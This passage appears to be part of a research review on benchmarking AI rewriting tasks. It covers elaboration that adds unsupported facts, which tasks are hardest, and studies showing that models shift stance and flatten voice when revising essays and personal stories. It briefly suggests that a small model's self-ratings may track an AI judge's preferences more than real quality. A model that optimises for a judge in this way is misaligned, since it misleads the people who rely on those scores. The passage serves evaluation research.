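Alpaca-PaLM 2 made the texts shorter. The others made them longer but lost much of the original content, judging by their reverse entailment. Asked to elaborate on the advantages of JavaScript, for example, a model may write a new passage about JavaScript and leave out the rest of the source.

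The entailment score of 0.99 in the last row is poor evidence that the model made nothing up. Taken literally, it would mean that texts four times as long as their sources added almost no new information. Shu and colleagues had also rewarded the model for high entailment scores during training.

Padding can pass as elaboration in other tests too. The prompt for Zhu and colleagues' judge includes a product description in note form, with a brand, a designer and an octopus print. The sample answer, which the prompt labels good, turns the notes into full sentences but adds no facts. Their sample elaboration of a passage about opening a restaurant is a few words shorter than the original and omits the porters from a list of staff.

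A system also has to add the right kind of detail. In an elaborated version of the message to Sam, "so I need to look after him" is a plausible inference from the fever. "Fevers in children usually pass within a few days" is a general claim that a rater can look up. "He's been ill since last night" is a private fact that only the sender can confirm, so a rater can judge whether it is relevant but not whether it is made up.

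Private messages mostly need details that only the sender knows. A system would often do better to ask the user for them or leave a gap than to guess, but a benchmark that requires a finished text would probably score a question or a gap as a failure.

Models also invent content when they aren't asked to elaborate. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) had GPT-3.5 translate texts between English and French and simplify them. When both tasks were in one prompt, 100 outputs contained 23 errors, 14 of which were unsupported additions. Translating first and simplifying afterwards cut the total to between six and eight, but the second step could repeat a mistake from the first. In a small follow-up with GPT-4o mini, giving the model the source text again restored some lost details but corrected none of the seven inherited errors.

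### Which task is hardest

Two benchmarks cover most of these tasks together, and both used a language model to score the outputs. Their results differ on which task is hardest.

Zhu and colleagues tested a small model that runs on a phone, with InstructGPT, a much larger OpenAI model from 2022, as a backup on a server. The small model rewrote the text and then rated its own output. If its confidence fell below a threshold, the phone passed the request to the server. This helped paraphrasing and elaborating more than formalising, shortening and proofreading. When the server handled about a quarter of the paraphrasing and elaborating requests, their success rate rose from 83% to 95%.

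The small model must have been good at identifying its own failures. At a success rate of 83%, 17 of every 100 rewrites fail, and a random 25 of those 100 would include only about four failures. Replacing all four would have raised the rate to 87%. But the small model had learned to rate itself from a large model's verdicts, which were produced with the same prompt later used to judge success. It may have learned to predict the judge's preferences as much as the quality of a rewrite.

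In WRAVAL, by contrast, small models did well at elaborating and badly at shortening. The table shows scores out of 100, and the first row averages seven models with up to 4 billion parameters and no extra training.

| Model | Shorten | Professional | Add emoji | Elaborate | Proofread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small models, average | 62 | 72 | 66 | 83 | 88 |
| Phi-4, 4 billion parameters | 77 | 76 | 71 | 96 | 91 |
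| Phi-4 after extra training | 94 | 82 | 77 | 96 | 91 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 98 | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94 |

Benedict and colleagues report that models did worst on shortening, professional tone and emoji, though they scored about as low on requests to be witty. The gap between the small models and Claude Haiku 3.5, which runs in the cloud, is 36 points for shortening and 14 or 15 for elaborating. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since the largest of three Qwen3 models did worst on shortening. The models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters scored 69, 75 and 62.

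The judge may explain part of the disagreement, because it can easily detect that a shortened text has dropped something but cannot check whether a fluent elaboration is true. Zhu and colleagues also used real messages, while Benedict and colleagues used model-generated ones. The order of difficulty will remain uncertain until people rate the same outputs for every task.

Training improves small models more reliably than increasing their size does. Benedict and colleagues report gains of up to ten points from about 100 training examples, but their table shows larger ones, including 17 points for Phi-4 on shortening. A language model was the judge here too, so it isn't clear how much better readers would find the outputs.

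### What is known about current frontier models

A search found no published human ratings of the strongest models of late 2026 on formalising, paraphrasing, shortening or elaborating. The closest evidence comes from related tasks.

In *HyperStyler* (2026), people compared several systems' rewrites with the source texts and chose whichever version sounded more like a particular author. GPT-5.4 scored 0.47, which suggests that its rewrites were no closer to the author's style than the unchanged texts. A specialised system scored 0.61, a statistically significant difference. GPT-5.4 kept the content about as well as the best systems did, so its main weakness was that it changed the style too little or in the wrong direction. Imitating one person is harder than writing formally, and doing well at one wouldn't guarantee doing well at the other.

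Readers don't always prefer a model's version, even when it improves the text. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* tended to prefer model-improved scientific texts, especially for clarity and excitement, but preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. On trustworthiness and authenticity, some raters clearly favoured the human texts and others the model's.

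GPT-5-Chat avoided the mistakes with "obligations" and "A.A." that the small Phi Silica made, and larger models keep to length limits better, so current models probably make fewer crude errors. There is no comparable evidence for elaboration, where the main question is whether the added facts are true. Neither the entailment scores nor the judges in these tests could show that.

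## Changes of meaning and voice in longer texts

A benchmark that scores rewrites one at a time can miss bias in a system's errors. Suppose two systems each revise 100 opinion essays, and raters find that each system changed the writer's position in ten of them. Both systems score 90%. But the first changed five essays from support to opposition and five from opposition to support, while the second changed all ten from opposition to support. If errors in both directions were equally likely, all ten would go the same way only about 0.2% of the time. The second system is almost certainly biased, and a newspaper that used it to edit readers' letters would misrepresent their opinions.

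Other habits are too slight for raters to penalise in a single text. If a story uses "I", "me" and similar words 25 times and the rewrite uses them 23 times, few readers would notice. But a loss of that size across hundreds of stories shows that the system makes personal writing less personal. Two studies from spring 2026 looked for such patterns.

### Essays about money and self-driving cars

In the experiment reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 native English speakers in the United States each wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with a GPT-4o mini chat window they could use as they liked. They later divided the second group into 28 who had used the model lightly or not at all and 27 who had let it write much of the essay.

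The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among the heavy users than among the people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the unaided essays were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be. The light users' essays resembled the unaided ones.

This doesn't show that the model led anyone to give up an opinion. The researchers randomly chose who had the chat window, but participants decided how much to use it, and people without a firm view on money may have been readier to let a model write for them. Comparing all 55 people with the 45 would have avoided this problem. The questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to AI and writing habits but not opinions about money, so the researchers couldn't compare an essay's stance with its writer's. Some of the neutrality may also have come from the users' requests. One participant asked for an objective opening,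 then a subjective paragraph, then one that did justice to both.

The second part of the study is closer to everyday rewriting. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the students revised their own work. The researchers gave the same drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with and without the expert's comments. They asked separately for a general revision, a minimal edit, a grammar edit, a completion and an expansion.

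The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of each word class, such as nouns or adjectives, by less than 5%. The models' general revisions increased the frequency of adjectives by 57% to 90%, positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%.

To compare content, the researchers converted each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model calculates so that similar texts get similar lists. They then drew an arrow from each draft to its revision on a two-dimensional map. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were longer and, for all three companies, pointed in much the same direction, towards an area with no student essays. Judging by the printed examples, many of the revised essays cautiously support self-driving cars and include paragraphs on testing and regulation.

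In one case, Claude Haiku changed a student's conclusion when asked for a grammar edit. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The model wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America is not ready, "until we can implement them efficiently". It dropped "perhaps", added a condition and reversed the student's reason, which now counts against the conclusion.

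GPT-5 mini's grammar edit of another essay changed the meaning more subtly. The student wrote that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". The edited version says this is only "likely", and only "in the near term", which turns the student's opposition to the technology into doubt about its timing.

#### How minimal the requests were

The study's most surprising claim is that models distort essays even when users ask for minimal or grammar-only edits, but the wording of the requests weakens it. The "minimal" prompt told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which encourages a complete rewrite. On a measure of vocabulary change that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often, the students' revisions scored about 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku scored higher with the "minimal" prompt (0.57) than with the general revision prompt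 (0.48).

The grammar prompt asked only for grammar edits, and without the expert's comments it shifted the essays much less. GPT-5 mini's shift in the embeddings was 0.05 for grammar edits, 0.24 for minimal edits and 0.36 for expansions. With a different embedding model, adding the comments roughly tripled its shift for grammar edits, from 0.013 to 0.042. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so the model received conflicting instructions. Much of what the study shows for grammar edits may therefore be ordinary overcorrection, or the model acting on the comments. In either case, reversing the reason in the student's conclusion is a serious error.

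### Personal stories

Van Nuenen found in *Voice Under Revision* (2026) that larger models also change different writers' texts in a common direction. The study used 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit posts, written memories and transcribed oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each story under three requests: to improve it while preserving its meaning, to simply rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

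Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style. When asked to improve the story, all three models shifted each feature in the same direction as one another. On average, contractions fell by 31%, first-person pronouns by 9% and the share of function words, such as "the" and "of", by 8%. Vocabulary became about 50% more varied, commas became 67% more frequent, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The rewrites also used fewer words like "because" and more phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back".

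One narrator described a break-up in long, breathless sentences, ending with "I can't stop crying". GPT-5.4 split the sentences into tidy ones and changed the ending to "I cannot stop crying". A rater could approve each change on its own, but the breathlessness helped convey the narrator's distress.

The table shows the average change over the 13 features, in standard deviations. By convention, a change above 0.8 is large. The last column gives the number of "improve" rewrites that van Nuenen could match to the right source text by style alone.

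| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Keep the voice | Matched, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 | 3 |

Leaving the word "improve" out of the prompt made little difference. Asking the models to keep the voice reduced the average change by 32%, but the choice of model mattered more. GPT-5.4 with no instruction about voice changed the stories less than the other two models did when told to preserve it.

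The voice request also did more to limit what the models add than what they remove. It cut the increase in word length and emotional vocabulary by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. With Claude Sonnet, the request sometimes backfired. In one story, the narrator messages a stranger online who seems unhappy, and Claude's voice-preserving version adds "one evening" and "Something inside me shifted." Across all the stories, Claude's rewrites were more alike when it was asked to preserve the writer's voice than when it was asked only to improve the text.

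#### Matching rewrites to their sources

Van Nuenen measured each rewrite's distance from all 300 source texts, using features such as word length and letter patterns, and checked whether the closest was its own source. Guessing would match one rewrite in 300, and the method did little better on rewrites by Claude and Gemini.

This result is less serious than it sounds. A human reader could match nearly all the stories by their content, and the test can fail even when a model preserves the differences in style between writers. Suppose three stories have average word lengths of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 letters, and a model adds 0.4 to each. The rewrites, at 4.4, 4.6 and 4.8, are all closest to the third story, so only one matches its source, although the writers differ from one another exactly as before. Subtracting the average change before matching would distinguish this case from a real loss of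 individuality.

Claude's rewrites did lose some variety. They were on average 9% closer to their common centre than the source texts were, but this is a much smaller loss than a matching rate near chance suggests.

### What the distances mean

Both studies used the embedding model MiniLM but drew opposite conclusions. Van Nuenen found an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between a story and its rewrite, compared with 0.22 for random pairs, and concluded that the rewrites largely kept the meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* treats movement in the same kind of embedding as evidence that the meaning changed.

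Neither study had people rate the meaning of the same texts, so it is unclear how large a distance signals a changed claim. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), which uses MiniLM to measure originality, acknowledges that such scores can't distinguish new wording from new ideas. Replacing half of an essay's vocabulary may produce a large distance without altering the argument, while the distance may be small when "perks" and "cons" are swapped, even though the meaning changes.

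Another weakness is that all 86 essays concern self-driving cars. Their common direction could come from a general tendency towards moderate positions, a bias in favour of new technology or stock phrases that models use on this subject. Essays on a dozen topics would help to separate these explanations.

The models that revised the essays were also their companies' smaller, cheaper ones. Van Nuenen's results suggest that larger models still change texts in a common direction, though GPT-5.4's smaller changes suggest that developers can weaken this tendency.

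The effect also seems to depend on the source text. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, had three open models edit 1,000 human texts under 31 prompts, producing 273,420 edited versions for analysis. Vocabulary became only slightly more varied. Simple measures of style were much worse at telling edited texts from human ones than at telling them from texts written entirely by AI. Their sources included Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts, which are already formal. Van Nuenen likewise found smaller changes in the written memories than in the less formal Reddit posts.

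These studies rely little on human judgment. The people who wrote about money rated their own essays on statements such as "I felt the essay was written in my voice", but GPT-4o labelled the essays' positions. The 86 students did not rate the models' versions of their work. Van Nuenen used no human readers and says it is unclear which changes people would notice.

### How a benchmark could measure these changes

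#### The author's own revision

Revision is supposed to change a text, so a benchmark needs some idea of how much change is normal. The author's own revision provides one, but it doesn't work as a reference rewrite because the author is entitled to change the thesis and a rewriting system isn't. One student's first draft about self-driving cars weighed both sides and ended warily, and both the student and GPT-5 mini changed its thesis. After reading the expert's comments, the student added that "we should not popularize self-driven cars". GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision of the same draft, ended with "I support the continued development and careful integration" of the cars.

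Students also leave mistakes in place. One draft says that readers are bound to have "encountered of one these distracted drivers", and the student's revision keeps the phrase. The students' work is therefore more useful as a measure of how much, and in what direction, people change their own texts. To be fair, the comparison should also match a model asked only to fix grammar with writers who only proofread.

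#### The author's ratings

Only the author knows which position an essay was meant to defend. Before showing authors any rewrite, researchers could ask them to mark their position on a five-point scale and say how certain they are. After reading the rewrite, authors could judge whether it still expresses that position, with the same certainty and in their own voice. Asking about each of these separately matters because authors can be satisfied with a text that doesn't sound like them.

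However, authors can miss changes in their own style. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people edit model-written drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apologies until the drafts sounded like them. The participants thought the results were as true to their style as texts they had written unaided. But a model trained to recognise authors placed the edited texts closer to model-written prose than to the participants' unaided writing. The correlation between its scores and the participants' ratings was only 0.24.

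The participants may have overlooked traces of the model, or the measure may have picked up features they don't care about. Their edited texts were also more alike than their unaided ones, and no author could have noticed this from a single text.

#### Scores over sets of texts

A benchmark can detect a bias in one direction by counting how often each starting position becomes each final one. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) did this for 112 debate topics. A model wrote an argument taking one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and a second call to the same model identified the position from the text. A five-by-five table gives the counts.

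None of the nine models kept more than 70% of positions under the default settings. GPT-5.4 almost always kept "agree strongly" but kept "agree" only 15% of the time. Moderate positions often became extreme, so a benchmark shouldn't assume that models always push towards the middle, although the heavy users' essays about money tended to be neutral.

The models in this test wrote from scratch. To adapt the test to rewriting, the rows could hold the positions that authors stated, and the columns could hold the positions that readers found in the rewrites. People should do at least some of the reading, because Kaliutau found that language-model judges miss changes in meaning more often when the surrounding prose has also changed.

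Measuring loss of variety requires a different score. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) calculates each text's average similarity to all the others in its group, and repeats this with several similarity measures because no single one captures diversity. A benchmark could compare this average for the source texts, the writers' own revisions and a system's rewrites. If the rewrites are much more alike than the writers' revisions, the system is making different writers sound the same.

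A third score could measure whether readers can still tell the writers apart. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* tests this with messages that people had rated for qualities such as hostility. Polishing by Llama 3.1 8B changed 36% of the words and word pieces, and the correlation between a classifier's estimates of hostility and the human ratings fell to 42% of its original value. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the text but kept at least 89% of each social signal, so rewording alone doesn't explain the loss.

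Retraining the classifier on polished messages recovered only 39% of the performance it had lost on hostility. Most of the rest was probably unrecoverable, because polishing had made hostile and mildly dismissive messages nearly identical. Some people want their hostility softened when they ask a model to polish an angry message, so the benchmark would also need writers to report which feelings they meant to show.
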